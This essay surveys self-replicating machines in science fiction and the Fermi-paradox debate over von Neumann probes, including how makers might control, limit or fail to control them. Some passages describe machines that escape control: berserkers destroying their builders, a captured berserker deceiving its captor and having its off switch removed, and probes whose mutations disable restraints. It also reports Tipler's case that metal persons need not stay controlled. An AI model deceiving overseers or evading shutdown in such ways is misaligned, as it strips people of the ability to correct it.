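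In *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, Taylor and Dorin compare the formula to the robots' DNA. In von Neumann's terms, the robots capture the constructor (the factory) but not the tape (the formula). Unlike most of the machines discussed here, they also disobey. One of the factory's scientists had experimented with giving robots human feelings such as pain and irritability, and the robots came to despise the people they worked for.

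### Machines that design their successors

The British writer S. Fowler Wright used neither the formula nor the revolt in "Automata", which the American magazine *Weird Tales* published in 1929. Its machines eventually no longer need people to service them. They reproduce, then begin designing their own offspring, and humanity dies out. Wright treated this as the next stage of evolution and thought that only "a war sufficiently disastrous to destroy the world's machinery" could have prevented it.

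John W. Campbell, an influential American writer and editor, used the same device with friendlier machines. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), people and intelligent machines live together peacefully until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a better machine to fight them, that machine leads to a better one still, and the last in the series drives the invaders off, though by then no people are left. In "The Machine" (1935), the inhabitants of another planet have a thinking machine make better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after them so well that they degenerate and begin to worship it, and it leaves to let them recover.

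Campbell's machines stay well-meaning however many times they redesign themselves, which is a large assumption. Philip K. Dick assumed the opposite in "Second Variety" (1953). In a long war between East and West, the Western side builds small killing robots called claws, which attack anyone not wearing a protective band. The claws repair themselves and build more claws. They become too dangerous for their designers to go near, so people leave them to reproduce alone, and the claws start designing new types that look human. One resembles a wounded soldier and another a small boy with a teddy bear, and troops let them into their bunkers. By the end, the types are making weapons to use against each other.

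It is hard to say whether the claws disobey. People built the first ones to kill the enemy and spare anyone wearing a band. The later types kill soldiers on both sides, but no human designed them or gave them any orders. The original safeguard could last only as long as each generation of machines built it into the next.

### The factory that keeps delivering

A self-copying factory can also be useful. In A. E. van Vogt's "M 33 in Andromeda" (1943), human explorers defeat a hostile intelligence the size of a galaxy by building a self-reproducing machine that manufactures torpedoes and does what they want. The story appeared five years before von Neumann's lecture, but the torpedo has the same role as device F, the extra product in his design.

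In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), survivors of a world war try to stop a network of automatic factories that engineers set up during the war to supply the country with food and consumer goods. The network has kept running since the war ended, using up the raw materials the survivors need to produce things for themselves. They wreck a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. They make up a meaningless complaint about the milk, and a machine comes to investigate, but they can't persuade it to end the deliveries. Finally, they trick neighbouring factories into fighting over tungsten.

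The fighting almost destroys their local factory, which responds by shooting out a torrent of metal seeds that grow into miniature factories. The survivors' attack has spread the factories they were trying to get rid of. The network keeps doing the job its designers gave it against the survivors' wishes, because they can complain about a product such as milk but have no way to cancel the service.

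Dick may have taken the idea of self-copying machines from von Neumann. Freitas and Merkle cite a claim that he finished the story by October 1954, which would put it before Moore's article on artificial plants and possibly before Kemeny's popular account. Dick wrote about von Neumann's game theory, so they suggest that he had probably read von Neumann on self-replication too. That is a guess, and he could just as easily have got the idea from stories like Wright's.

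### Crabs and barges

In "Crabs on the Island" (1958), by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, an inventor wants his machines to evolve. His party lands on a deserted island with one self-copying, crab-shaped robot and leaves various metals around for it to use. He expects the crabs to compete as they multiply, and the competition to produce better and better weapons. The crabs do become larger and more dangerous, until a big one detects the metal in the inventor's false teeth and kills him for it.

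No crab disobeys him. He set up conditions in which the crabs best at getting metal would make the most copies of themselves, and he forgot that his own teeth were metal. A crab that spared people with metal teeth would have had slightly less metal for making copies.

In Poul Anderson's "Epilogue" (1962), machines evolve for much longer. They begin as self-copying barges that extract minerals from seawater, an idea that Freitas and Merkle trace to Moore. Travellers return to Earth after about three billion years and find that the barges' descendants have become a whole world of metal plants and animals, which nobody in the story intended. Moore had relied on harvesting to keep his plants in check, and he didn't discuss what would happen if the harvesters never came.

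### Saberhagen's berserkers

Machines had outlived their makers in fiction well before 1963, and they were not always dangerous. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), three robots from a distant planet visit Earth to find out where their ancestors came from. They learn that people designed those ancestors and took them when fleeing a dying Earth. The people died on the way, but the robots settled on another world, reproduced and evolved. In Joseph Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), the last robots on Earth try and fail to build more of their kind before they corrode.

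Theodore Sturgeon came much closer to the berserker in "There Is No Defense" (1948), whose "Invader" is a spaceship left over from an ancient interstellar war and programmed to wipe out organic life. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Berserkers* lists it as a precursor. The idea was therefore about fifteen years old when Saberhagen published his first berserker story. He gave it a name and returned to it for more than forty years. The encyclopedia suggests that the resulting myth may have more power than any single story in the series.

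Fred Saberhagen invented the berserker on the spur of the moment because he had a puzzle and needed an enemy to go with it. *Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963) describes a machine not much smaller in cross-section than New Jersey. It can reduce the surface of an inhabited planet to dust and steam in two days, and it has a beam that stops any brain, human or electronic, from planning ahead. Two human ships have to hold it off until a third arrives. The berserker offers one of the pilots a simplified game of checkers, apparently to find out whether the beam is working on him.

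The pilot has his trained animal play for him, using a couple of hundred small boxes. Each box is marked with a position in the game and holds beads whose colours stand for possible moves. The animal finds the box that matches the current position, draws a bead without looking and makes that move. After a loss, it throws away the beads it used. Within a few hours the animal is playing perfectly, although nothing in the cabin understands the game. The berserker holds its fire until it is too late.

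### Who built them, and what for

In this first story, nobody knows who made the berserkers. They come from a war between unknown empires, and their "long-dead masters" set them to destroy anything alive. The makers built the story's berserker as a "random factor" to release in enemy territory. The characters think it chooses its tactics using the decay of radioactive atoms inside it, so that no opponent could predict them even in theory.

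Randomness affects only the machine's tactics, which even its makers couldn't have predicted. It may attack, retreat, wait for hours or start a conversation, all to carry out its basic command to destroy every living thing it meets.

The web page for *Berserker* (Saberhagen, 1967), the first collection of the stories, describes the conflict as "a war of mutual extinction" between two alien races. Later books call the makers the Builders and their enemies the Red Race. The berserkers killed the Red Race and, very soon afterwards, the Builders. Either the Builders had not protected themselves from their own weapon, or some unknown malfunction had removed the protection.

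Under the first explanation, the machines did exactly as they were told. Skulls in the Stars' *Fred Saberhagen's Berserker* (2017), a blog post on the first book, takes this view and says they followed their programming "to the letter". Under the second, the order changed and the machines obeyed the new version. They don't rebel in either case, and the original stories don't require them to hate anyone. In 1963 Saberhagen called the berserker's war on life "unconscious", although the page for the collection advertises "self-aware computers more intelligent than any human".

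Jack Williamson had already shown that a machine can obey too well while its maker is still alive. In "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots are instructed to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They guard people so thoroughly that they allow hardly any activity, and they operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. Their inventor had made sure that nobody, including himself, could tamper with the instructions. Saberhagen evidently saw the connection, since berserkers meet Williamson's robots in his 1996 story "The Bad Machines".

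### How they choose whom to kill

The command covers all life, but a berserker treats some lives as more urgent targets than others. In "Some Events at the Templar Radiant" (1979), a scientist named Sabel questions a captured berserker that offers him information in exchange for lives to destroy. He brings it a laboratory animal, but the machine wants a human, and the deal falls through.

Berserkers do not kill everyone immediately. They call people who help them "goodlife" and people who resist "badlife." According to Dark Worlds Quarterly, a magazine about old genre fiction, the series really begins with its second story, "Goodlife" (1963), about a man whom a berserker has kept alive since childhood. In *Wings Out of Shadow* (1974), another story on Baen's site, a collaborator named Greenleaf says he prefers berserkers to human masters because they want people to die, not to suffer, and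 will kill him quickly once they have no more use for him. But he has an interest in believing this, and the machine he serves has just threatened him with "unpleasant stimuli" if he fails.

All this is consistent with the basic command, which specifies the final result but leaves the order of events to the machine. A live collaborator can help kill many other people, so a berserker has reason to keep him alive for a while. The berserkers will talk and bargain, but any settlement they agree to is temporary.

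### Repairing and building one another

People usually think of Saberhagen's berserkers as self-copying machines, and over the series as a whole they are. Automated bases, some the size of asteroids, repair damaged berserkers and build new ones. Saberhagen spread the work of copying across a fleet and its factories, much as Čapek had done with his robots, so individual warships don't need to copy themselves.

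The early berserker stories make little of self-reproduction. The machine in *Without a Thought* is aware that damage has been weakening it, and that a thousand years earlier it would have swept the human ships aside. In *Stone Place* (1965), a soldier boarding a berserker reflects that all of them have a rotten spot somewhere under the skin, because the galaxy's living things have been fighting them for fifty thousand years. These machines are very old and in poor repair, and they don't sound like the latest generation of a population that reproduces quickly.

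In the same story, a little over two hundred human ships meet about three hundred berserkers, whose computers can link into a single brain. The humans lose fifteen ships and about eight thousand men. They destroy some ninety berserkers, and another 176 are captured or wreck themselves. At least thirty escape. A man recording the result expects a long hunt for them but believes their power as a fleet is broken.

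His confidence would be misplaced if the thirty could reach a working base with enough material, because four doublings would turn them into 480. He doesn't mention this possibility. In *Wings Out of Shadow*, too, the berserkers make up for their losses by other means. They have lost many machines while chasing a ship full of refugees, so they plan to send nine captured human fighters into the attack ahead of their own.

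In these stories, reproduction mainly explains how the weapon has lasted so long. The berserkers of 1963 and 1965 are frightening because each one can kill a planet and none will stop, which would be true even if no more were ever built.

### Why nobody can call them off

The berserkers' Builders are dead, but their machines might still respond to the right signal. Saberhagen explored this possibility in the story of Sabel's captured berserker. Sabel finds the wreck half buried in rock that had melted and then hardened around it. He wants the old astronomical observations in its memory, but he can't decode them because the Builders protected the memory with a cipher that the largest computer in existence couldn't break before the end of the universe.

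He reasons that the Builders must sometimes have needed to approach their machines to test them, so there must be some way to disable the basic command to kill and leave the rest working. His computer finds that connecting a small cylinder containing radioactive caesium across two points in the arming mechanism will keep that command off for thirty years, the half-life of the caesium.

So a berserker has something like an off switch, but to use it someone has to capture the machine nearly intact, study its brain while it is running, and install a part by hand. The procedure works on one berserker at a time and wears off after thirty years.

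It fails even on this one machine. With the cylinder in place, the berserker acknowledges Sabel's orders and follows them exactly. He tells it to play its records into his recorder, and it fills the recorder with noise, because he described the format he needed but didn't order the machine to use it. When he demands intelligible records on his next visit, it shows him a forged image of a legendary queen and directs him to the place where she supposedly lies in suspended animation. The woman he finds there is an impostor from a group of people who serve the berserkers, and she keeps him busy while her friends dig the machine out. Near the end, Sabel notices the caesium cylinder, with a piece of cut wire attached, in the pocket of one of them and hears the berserker coming towards him through the rock.

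Saberhagen doesn't make clear how much of the deception the machine planned while the cylinder was in place. Either way, Sabel's switch depended on nobody else wanting to undo it.

### Later machines, other motives

The berserkers became so well known that people named a possible answer to the Fermi paradox after them. Later novelists wrote variations on them, and most of the changes concern the makers.

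Gregory Benford's series beginning with *In the Ocean of Night* (1977) replaces the leftover weapon with a civilisation of intelligent machines hostile to organic life. The machines have purposes of their own, so it no longer makes sense to ask whether they are obeying anyone. Even if their original makers came back, those makers would have no particular authority over the machines.

In Arthur C. Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), by contrast, the machines work as planned. Black monoliths multiply inside Jupiter until the planet collapses and ignites as a small star. One character explains the process by describing a von Neumann machine that could mine the whole surface of the Moon. The new star warms the moon Europa, where life might one day become intelligent. It also kills the simpler creatures that float in Jupiter's clouds, even though the monoliths are under control and serve a benevolent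 purpose.

In David Brin's "Lungfish", from a 1986 collection, various civilisations have sent probes to the solar system with different missions, and the probes have fought each other there. At least one faction resembles the berserkers but others do not, so the fate of a young species depends partly on which machines survived.

In Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987), machines lie to humanity before they attack. Visitors in different countries tell conflicting stories about who they are and what is coming, and the machines prepare to destroy the Earth while governments try to work out whom to believe. A second group of machines opposes the first and rescues a few people. In the sequel, *Anvil of Stars* (1992), some of the survivors set out to find whoever built the killer machines. The builders may still be alive, and if so, they could have called the machines off but chose not to.

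Other writers have changed the reason for the killing. The Inhibitors in Alastair Reynolds's *Revelation Space* (2000) and its sequels follow a very long-term plan that may turn out to be benevolent. In Jack McDevitt's *Cauldron* (2007), the "omegas" that ravage the galaxy are berserkers only by accident, and their destruction is in effect a cry for help.

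## Would any sensible civilisation launch such probes?

In 1980 Frank Tipler argued in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* that humans are the only intelligent species in the galaxy, because any other would have launched self-copying probes that would be here by now. A Catalan magazine published a translation a year later, *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler, 1981). The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman instead explained the missing probes by arguing that any civilisation intelligent enough to build one would realise that it shouldn't.

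Tipler credited the core of his argument to earlier writers, including Enrico Fermi, Dyson and Michael Hart. In 1975 Hart began with what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now, and reasoned that if such beings existed, some would have come. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), Tipler added von Neumann's machines, which could build each new generation from local material at no further cost to their makers.

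### Tipler's argument, premise by premise

1. A species that can send radio messages between the stars has, or soon will have, rockets and computers at least as good as ours.
2. Within about a century it will be able to build a universal constructor that copies itself and has human-level intelligence.
3. It will have a reason to send at least one of these machines to another star.
4. The machines will then use the resources of each star they reach, and will explore the whole galaxy in less than 300 million years.
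5. No such machines are in the solar system.

He concluded that no such species has arisen elsewhere in the galaxy.

Tipler started from an assumption made by his opponents, the astronomers who listen for alien radio signals. They assume that human development is typical, since otherwise they would have no reason to think anyone else had discovered radio. Tipler asked them to assume the same about rockets, which humans began developing about 600 years before they suspected that radio waves existed.

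The claim about self-copying machines is a forecast. The computer experts Tipler cited expected such machines within a century, and he thought humanity could not start exploring the galaxy at once because it lacked them, not because it lacked good rockets. If other species lost interest or destroyed themselves before building such machines, each would be able to communicate for no more than a century or so. Using Sagan's optimistic estimate that the galaxy produces one communicating civilisation every ten years, Tipler calculated that only about ten would exist at any time, most of them too far apart to talk.

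He argued that almost any reason for sending radio messages is also a reason for sending a probe. He repeated Bracewell's point that the sender of a probe doesn't have to guess which wavelength to use, and added that a probe can find species that never invented radio. If nothing else worked, he wrote, it could put a Coca-Cola sign a thousand miles wide in orbit to get their attention. The first species in the galaxy might wait millions of years for a radio reply, while a probe would send back information about another planetary system even if nobody lived there. A group within the species could launch a single machine without everyone's agreement, and the exploration would continue even if the civilisation died out.

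Tipler also proposed a much cheaper project. Freitas estimated that REPRO, which would travel at full speed from the start, would cost a hundred trillion dollars. In Tipler's plan, the makers would launch three slow probes on chemical rockets for about three billion dollars in total, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. The probes would take more than ten thousand years to reach the nearest stars, where each would build and fuel much faster probes from plans it carried.

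Tipler based his argument on the time the slow probes would take to cross the galaxy, about 300 million years. He also worked out a faster case, in which probes travel five light-years at a time at a twentieth of light speed and take a century to build each new probe. They would advance five light-years every 200 years and cross the galaxy in four million years. Both times are short compared with the age of the galaxy, which he gave as 11 to 18 billion years.

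The absence of probes is harder to establish than it looks, and even Tipler, who relied on it, put a question mark after the word "fact". He thought probes would probably have arrived when Earth had only single-celled life, so they would have had no reason to hide, and the asteroid belt would now be full of their debris. But he admitted that an advanced species could make itself undetectable if it wanted to. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) quotes a 1983 paper in which Freitas argued that our incomplete observations exclude only civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like" technology, and that millions of quieter ones might exist.

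### Keeping control, or not minding its loss

Tipler considered whether a species might refuse to build the machines for fear of losing control of them, since a faulty copy might lack the program that kept its parent obedient. He gave three reasons not to worry.

Engineers could build the control program into the machine's other instructions so thoroughly that a copy without it would not work. Tipler compared this to the restrictions biologists had placed on cells in recombinant DNA research. Alternatively, the probes could found colonies of the makers' own species wherever they landed, and the colonists could destroy any machine that escaped control. Or the makers might not mind losing control of the probes. A machine with human-level intelligence would be a person made of metal, and a civilisation that had outgrown racism would recognise it as an heir with the same right to freedom.

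The woven-in program, which a probe can't function without, is a serious engineering proposal. It guards against copies that lose their instructions, but not against instructions that were wrong from the start, such as a berserker's. Colonies would replace the problem of controlling distant machines with that of controlling distant people, who would have little reason to take instructions from a home world thousands of light-years away. It is also hard to see how a being can have a right to freedom if its makers have ensured that it can't exist without obeying them.

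### The letters of 1982

Tipler published a short version of his argument in *Physics Today* in April 1981, and the March 1982 issue printed some of the replies. *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982), a digest in William Corliss's newsletter *Science Frontiers*, summarises them. Some correspondents doubted that an intelligent civilisation would be stupid enough to build such machines, and thought it would be more fun to go in person. Others warned that the machines would consume huge amounts of energy and material and might turn on humans as unnecessary competitors. Space radiation might also alter their programs and memories, and so change their goals. One reader remarked that man was already a self-reproducing, energy-hungry machine with a tendency to explore, and had invaded the Earth.

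The worry about radiation concerns faulty machines, and Tipler's woven-in program was at least an attempt to deal with those. But even a machine that works correctly competes with anyone else who needs the metal and energy it uses to copy itself, as the inventor in Dneprov's island story discovers.

Tipler replied in the same issue with *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (Tipler, 1982). He sorted the criticisms into technical ones and those about "the sociology of possible extraterrestrial intelligent beings". He said he had already discussed most of the criticisms in his longer papers.

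### Sagan and Newman's refusal

Sagan and Newman published their answer, "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence", in 1983. They objected that treating humanity as unique went against everything astronomers had learned since Copernicus. They also thought expansion would be more like diffusion than a steadily advancing edge. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) quotes their suggestion that travellers had "intentionally bypassed" the solar system because intelligence was evolving here.

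Sagan and Newman's argument against the machines themselves is that self-copying probes endanger everyone, including whoever builds them. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, calls this argument "voluntary refrainment". A mutated probe might attack its home world. It might also lose the limit on its reproduction and keep copying itself until it had turned all the matter in the galaxy into probes. A wise and cautious civilisation would foresee this and refuse to build the first one. It would also have reason to stop other civilisations from building them, and Sagan and Newman suggested that some civilisations might build machines to prey on the probes.

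*Cosmological thinking* (2010) gives their figure for the runaway case: two million years to convert the entire mass of the galaxy. For machines as heavy as REPRO without its fuel, the population would have to double about 110 times, or once every 18,000 years. But the probes can't keep doubling without enough material nearby, and most of the galaxy's mass is in stars and dark matter, which nobody knows how to mine. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a version with about 10⁴⁷ probes after 150 generations. If the galaxy's mass were divided among that many probes, each would weigh a few hundredths of a gram at most, so the number can't be right for anything like a spacecraft.

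Tipler's probes would also stop copying after a set number, and Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of copying than he did. But the danger they described doesn't depend on the extreme figures. A probe that consumed a single inhabited planet would be bad enough, and anyone deciding whether to launch has to consider that a copy might not stop at the limit.

Tipler argued that there are no probes because no other civilisation exists to build them, while Sagan and Newman argued that other civilisations have refused to build them. Both sides expect the asteroids to hold no probes, so searching there more carefully won't settle the disagreement unless it turns up something.

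### Everyone has to refuse

A choice not to launch probes can explain why none are found in the solar system only if nearly every civilisation makes that choice. If the galaxy has produced 1,000 civilisations, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of ever launching a successful probe, the chance that none does is about one in 23,000. David Brin, the astronomer and novelist who later wrote "Lungfish", used the term non-exclusiveness for the principle that civilisations will behave differently from one another unless something forces them to conform.

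Wiley multiplies four quantities to estimate how many probes should have reached the solar system: the number of societies that have ever existed, the fraction that launch probes, the number of missions each undertakes, and the fraction of the galaxy each mission reaches. He assumes that there have been between 100,000 and 10 billion societies, counting colonies separately, that at least a tenth of them launch probes, that each of these undertakes one to ten missions, and that each mission reaches at least a hundredth of the galaxy. This gives between 100 and 100 billion probes, provided they all stay here after arriving. The expected number would fall below one only if fewer than one society in 1,000 launched probes, using his lowest figures for the other quantities, or fewer than one in 100 billion, using his highest.

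These calculations don't allow for civilisations all deciding against building the probes for the same reason, as Sagan and Newman expected. The danger is the same everywhere, and anyone capable of building the machines can work it out. But a reader of the 2012 Centauri Dreams article objected that nuclear weapons were suicidal too, and governments built tens of thousands of them. The comparison isn't exact, because most nuclear weapons have stayed in storage, and a stored probe would also be harmless. Still, governments built the weapons despite understanding the danger, and launching a single probe would be enough to cause a disaster.

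The refusal must also last for as long as the civilisation does, and during that time its people may want self-copying machines for other purposes. In *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022), the space engineer Alex Ellery calls such machines economically inevitable, since they could bring exponential growth in output for little initial capital. He wants to use them to industrialise the Moon. A civilisation that used them this way would already have solved much of the problem of building a probe.

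Wiley thinks the two sides were imagining different machines. On his account, Sagan and Newman pictured a civilisation slightly ahead of ours that recklessly adds self-copying to a probe like our own, while Tipler pictured one at least a thousand years ahead, with probes more intelligent than any human. Wiley recommends assuming the intelligent probe, and argues that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans spreading through the galaxy like a cancer, we shouldn't believe it of the probes either. But a civilisation can presumably build the crude probe well before the intelligent one, and refusal or wisdom will keep the galaxy safe only if every civilisation gets through the years in between without launching a crude one.

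### Policing a galaxy

If some civilisation is bound to launch such probes eventually, another might try to destroy them. Suppose a swarm starts 10,000 light-years from the second civilisation and spreads at Tipler's faster rate, one light-year every 40 years. The second civilisation can't learn of the swarm for 10,000 years, because light takes that long to arrive, and by then the swarm has a radius of 250 light-years. If hunter probes set out at once and fly non-stop at a twentieth of light speed, they meet the near edge of the swarm about 130,000 years later. By that time the swarm has a radius of about 3,500 light-years and has reached something like a hundred million stars, so the hunters would also have to copy themselves to deal with it.

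The police could respond faster if their machines were already stationed near every star. Only self-copying probes could occupy so many stars, so creating the police force would require the kind of launch that Sagan and Newman wanted to prevent, and somebody would have to guarantee that the police stayed loyal. There should also be a police machine in the solar system, which again raises the question of why we don't see it. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' 2026 essay suggested that a cautious civilisation could send out hunters with a very low mutation rate to destroy self-copying probes, and that the hunters could then wipe out the probes' builders as well.

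That leaves prevention before the first launch. If Moore's artificial plants had gone wrong, people could have seen it happening and harvested more of them. The people deciding whether to launch an interstellar probe may never have seen one go wrong, and they are deciding for every other inhabited planet in the galaxy as well as their own.

Tipler objected to restricting the machines at all. In a 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books, replying to a review by Martin Gardner, he noted that Sagan expected an advanced civilisation to stop intelligent machines from expanding through the galaxy. Tipler answered that humans are intelligent machines too, made of organic molecules. He concluded that an intelligent machine made of metal would also be a person, and that restricting its reproduction would be as wrong as restricting a black person's.

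Even if the machine is a person, a right to have children doesn't include a right to take apart somebody else's planet to make them. Tipler's view matters more as a prediction than as an ethical argument, because a single civilisation that shared it would let its machines multiply. His 1980 paper also proposed a woven-in control program, which Wiley considers one of the best answers to Sagan and Newman, although it is unclear how well the program would survive billions of copyings.

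### Brin's deadly probes

Tipler mentioned in 1980 that someone might release a destructive probe on purpose, though Wiley dismisses the possibility because he thinks neither side had it in mind. Tipler wrote that a species that didn't regard aliens as people might conclude that its best strategy was to colonise the galaxy before they could, or to destroy them. Brin developed the idea in "The Great Silence", his 1983 survey of explanations for the lack of evidence of aliens.

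Brin's scenario needs only a few paranoid or xenophobic civilisations. *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of Brin's paper, gives one in 10,000 as enough. Such a civilisation sends out self-copying machines that destroy other species soon after those species discover radio. In this scenario, we hear no signals because nobody survives long enough to send many, and nobody has settled the Earth for the same reason. Brin wrote that "it need only happen once" for this to become the normal state of the galaxy.

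People now call this the berserker hypothesis. In *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković calls it the deadly probes hypothesis and includes weapons created by accident.

The deadly-probes hypothesis has an advantage over Tipler's explanation and Sagan and Newman's because it allows intelligent life to be common and civilisations to be however varied and adventurous, since one launch overrides all their other choices. Science Frontiers quotes Brin's conclusion that only two of the explanations he surveyed, deadly probes and "Ecological Holocaust", were wholly consistent with both observation and non-exclusiveness. He found both depressing.

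The same reasoning extends beyond the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports a calculation for self-copying probes that travel between galaxies at a tenth of light speed. If one star in 100 quadrillion had launched such probes, they would have reached half of the visible universe by now. At close to the speed of light, one star in 100 quintillion would be enough, or about one star per billion galaxies.

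The main objection to the berserker hypothesis is that life on Earth has survived. Saberhagen's berserkers kill all life, and the Earth has had life for more than three billion years, about ten times as long as Tipler's slowest probes need to cross the galaxy. If such machines had been spreading for most of that time, they should have sterilised the Earth long before people appeared. The hypothesis works better if the machines ignore bacteria and wait for radio signals before they attack.

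Our survival since the invention of radio is much weaker evidence. A probe ten light-years away would detect a broadcast after ten years and, at a tenth of light speed, would need another hundred to arrive. Strong broadcasts began about a century ago, so only a probe within about nine light-years could have reached us by now. That range covers the solar system and a handful of nearby stars. But machines that had been copying themselves for hundreds of millions of years would probably have stationed a probe in the solar system. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute concluded in 2013 that even berserkers that copied themselves slowly, if they could destroy civilisations elsewhere, would very likely have found and destroyed us already.

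A defender can reply that nobody survives on a sterilised planet to raise the objection. This is true, but the probes would then have to be thorough enough to silence everyone else and still have missed us. Spacing them further apart could explain why none has reached us yet, but it would also give their targets more time. If the nearest probe is 50 light-years away, it will arrive about 550 years after our first strong broadcasts, and by then we might have settled other stars or launched probes of our own.

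## Could copying errors turn obedient probes into dangerous ones?

Sagan and Newman feared that a mutated probe might attack its makers or ignore the limit on its copying. This would require a copying error to get past any checks the makers built in, the altered probe to work well enough to reproduce, and the alteration to make it dangerous. Discussions of mutation often treat these conditions as a single claim, although the evidence for each is very different. It is fairly easy to estimate how often an error would get through, but nobody knows what share of altered probes would be dangerous, because no self-replicating probe exists to test.

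### How often would an error get through?

Suppose a probe's instructions take up a trillion bits (10¹²), about a ninth of what Freitas allowed for REPRO. Suppose also that each stored bit has a one-in-ten-billion chance (10⁻¹⁰) of being wrong when the probe copies it. A probe with only one set of instructions would put about 100 errors into each copy.

The usual remedy is to store several sets, compare them bit by bit and use the majority value. With three sets, a wrong bit gets through only if two sets are wrong in the same place. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is 3 × (10⁻¹⁰)², or 3 × 10⁻²⁰ per bit. With five sets, three have to be wrong in the same place. There are ten ways to choose those three, so the chance is 10 × (10⁻¹⁰)³, or 10⁻²⁹ per bit. Exploring the galaxy takes about 10¹¹ copyings, roughly one for each star.

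| Sets compared | Chance of a wrong bit | Result over 10¹¹ copyings |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10⁻¹⁰ | Every copy altered, with about 100 errors each |
| Three | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | About 3,000 altered copies |
| Five | 10⁻²⁹ | A one-in-a-million chance of even one altered copy |

The figure of 3,000 includes only copies that introduce a new error. Descendants also inherit earlier errors, and with hops of five light-years a probe might easily be 10,000 generations from home. If every altered probe could reproduce, about 30 million of the 100 billion would carry an inherited error. With five sets, the expected number of such probes would still be only about 0.01.

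These calculations hold only if errors strike each set independently. If one in ten billion raw errors changed the same bit in most of the sets at once, perhaps because the device that writes them was faulty, about 1,000 copies would be altered however many sets the probe compared. The comparing device must also work. An error in the description of that device could make all later errors more common. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) describes the equivalent in human cells, where damage to certain DNA-repair genes raises the mutation rate a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

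In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben recommend combining error-correcting codes with five sets of instructions, by analogy with the Space Shuttle's five computers. An error-correcting code adds check bits that reveal where an error is. One of the simplest adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can repair any single error among the seven. This takes much less memory than storing everything three times. Engineers can make errors as rare as they like by applying one code on top of another, as long as they have enough memory.

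How much space the memory takes up depends on what the probe can build. Five sets of a trillion bits would fit on an ordinary disk drive. But Ellery wants his lunar machines to store their programs in wire threaded through magnetic rings, as the Apollo guidance computer did, because it resists radiation and he thinks a machine could make it from lunar materials. At the density he gives, a single set of a trillion bits would fill a cube about 74 metres on each side. A machine that used this kind of memory would need a much shorter program.

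Wiley suggests another safeguard, a checksum, a number calculated from the full set of instructions. The parent could recalculate it from the copy and scrap the copy if the numbers differed. A 64-bit checksum misses a random error only about once in 18 billion billion times, so adding one to the three-set design would give better protection than five sets. A checksum alone would not work in this example, because the parent would have to scrap every copy.

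Wiley also compares probes with human cells. A body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, which is 100,000 times the number of probe replications needed to explore the galaxy. Yet many people never get cancer. He concludes that the risk of a cancerous probe arising anywhere in the galaxy should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, even before engineers improve on biology.

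Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, reject this comparison because one probe would contain many parts that each correspond to a cell, as well as complex software. The comparison is also flawed because a cancer almost always dies with the patient, while a mutated probe could go on reproducing for as long as it found material. Wiley's point about engineered memory is much stronger. Nicholson and Forgan agree with him that the risk of mutation wouldn't deter every civilisation from building probes.

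### What would make an altered probe dangerous?

In von Neumann's scheme, a mutation can disable an extra device without affecting reproduction. A probe's limit on copying could be such a device, and a single wrong bit might disable it. Producing a probe that hunts other probes would presumably take many changes that happened to work together, so the first dangerous mutant would probably be an ordinary probe that has lost a restraint.

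The risk then depends on how much of the program the restraint occupies. Suppose it takes up a million of the trillion bits, and any error there disables it but does no other harm. Among the 3,000 altered copies in the three-set design, the expected number without a working restraint is 0.003, so there is about one chance in 300 that the galaxy contains any such probe. If the restraint is spread over a billion bits, as it might be if it depended on the probe's general judgement, the expected number is three. Both sizes are guesses, but the comparison shows that copying errors are much less likely to disable a simple restraint than a complicated one.

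Ellery proposes building the copying limit into hardware, modeled on the telomere, a cap on the end of a chromosome. In most human cells, telomeres shorten with each division until the cell can't divide any more. The machine's memory would have a tail of blank memory cells. Before making each copy, the parent would physically remove one cell from the tail, and the offspring would inherit the shortened tail. With two offspring per machine in each generation, a tail of 13 cells would stop a lunar population at about 1.6 million machines.

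For exploring the galaxy, Ellery suggests a limit of 24 generations, which would produce more machines than the galaxy has stars. But 24 hops of five light-years reach only 120 light-years from home. Crossing the whole galaxy in such hops would take about 20,000 generations, and a limit that high would permit far more copies than the galaxy has material for. Ellery's generation limit could therefore control machines on the Moon, but it wouldn't prevent overpopulation by probes that had to cross the galaxy.

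A limit on the number of offspring each probe may have would work better across the galaxy. In Ellery's design, this requires a second counter, and he warns that if that counter failed, the machine might copy itself without limit, like a cancer cell. He would also store a computer virus in the machine to disable its control circuits if it began a third offspring.

### Mutants that feed on other probes

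In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutation might limit the spread of probes. Some mutants would take apart other probes because that is easier than mining rock, and these predators would keep the number of probes down. That might explain why none have reached us.

Wiley replied that predators would have trouble catching other probes. The original probes fly away from home at full speed, and a predator is no faster and has to stop to reproduce. A predator that arises on the eastern side of the expansion can never catch the probes heading west. It may stop probes from reaching the region beyond it, which Wiley calls a "predator shadow", but if several civilisations have launched probes, some of the other civilisations' probes will probably reach that region. Nicholson and Forgan accept most of this, but note that probes that stay behind at explored stars would still be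 exposed. Their simulation of 200,000 stars can't settle the question, because its probes never make copying mistakes.

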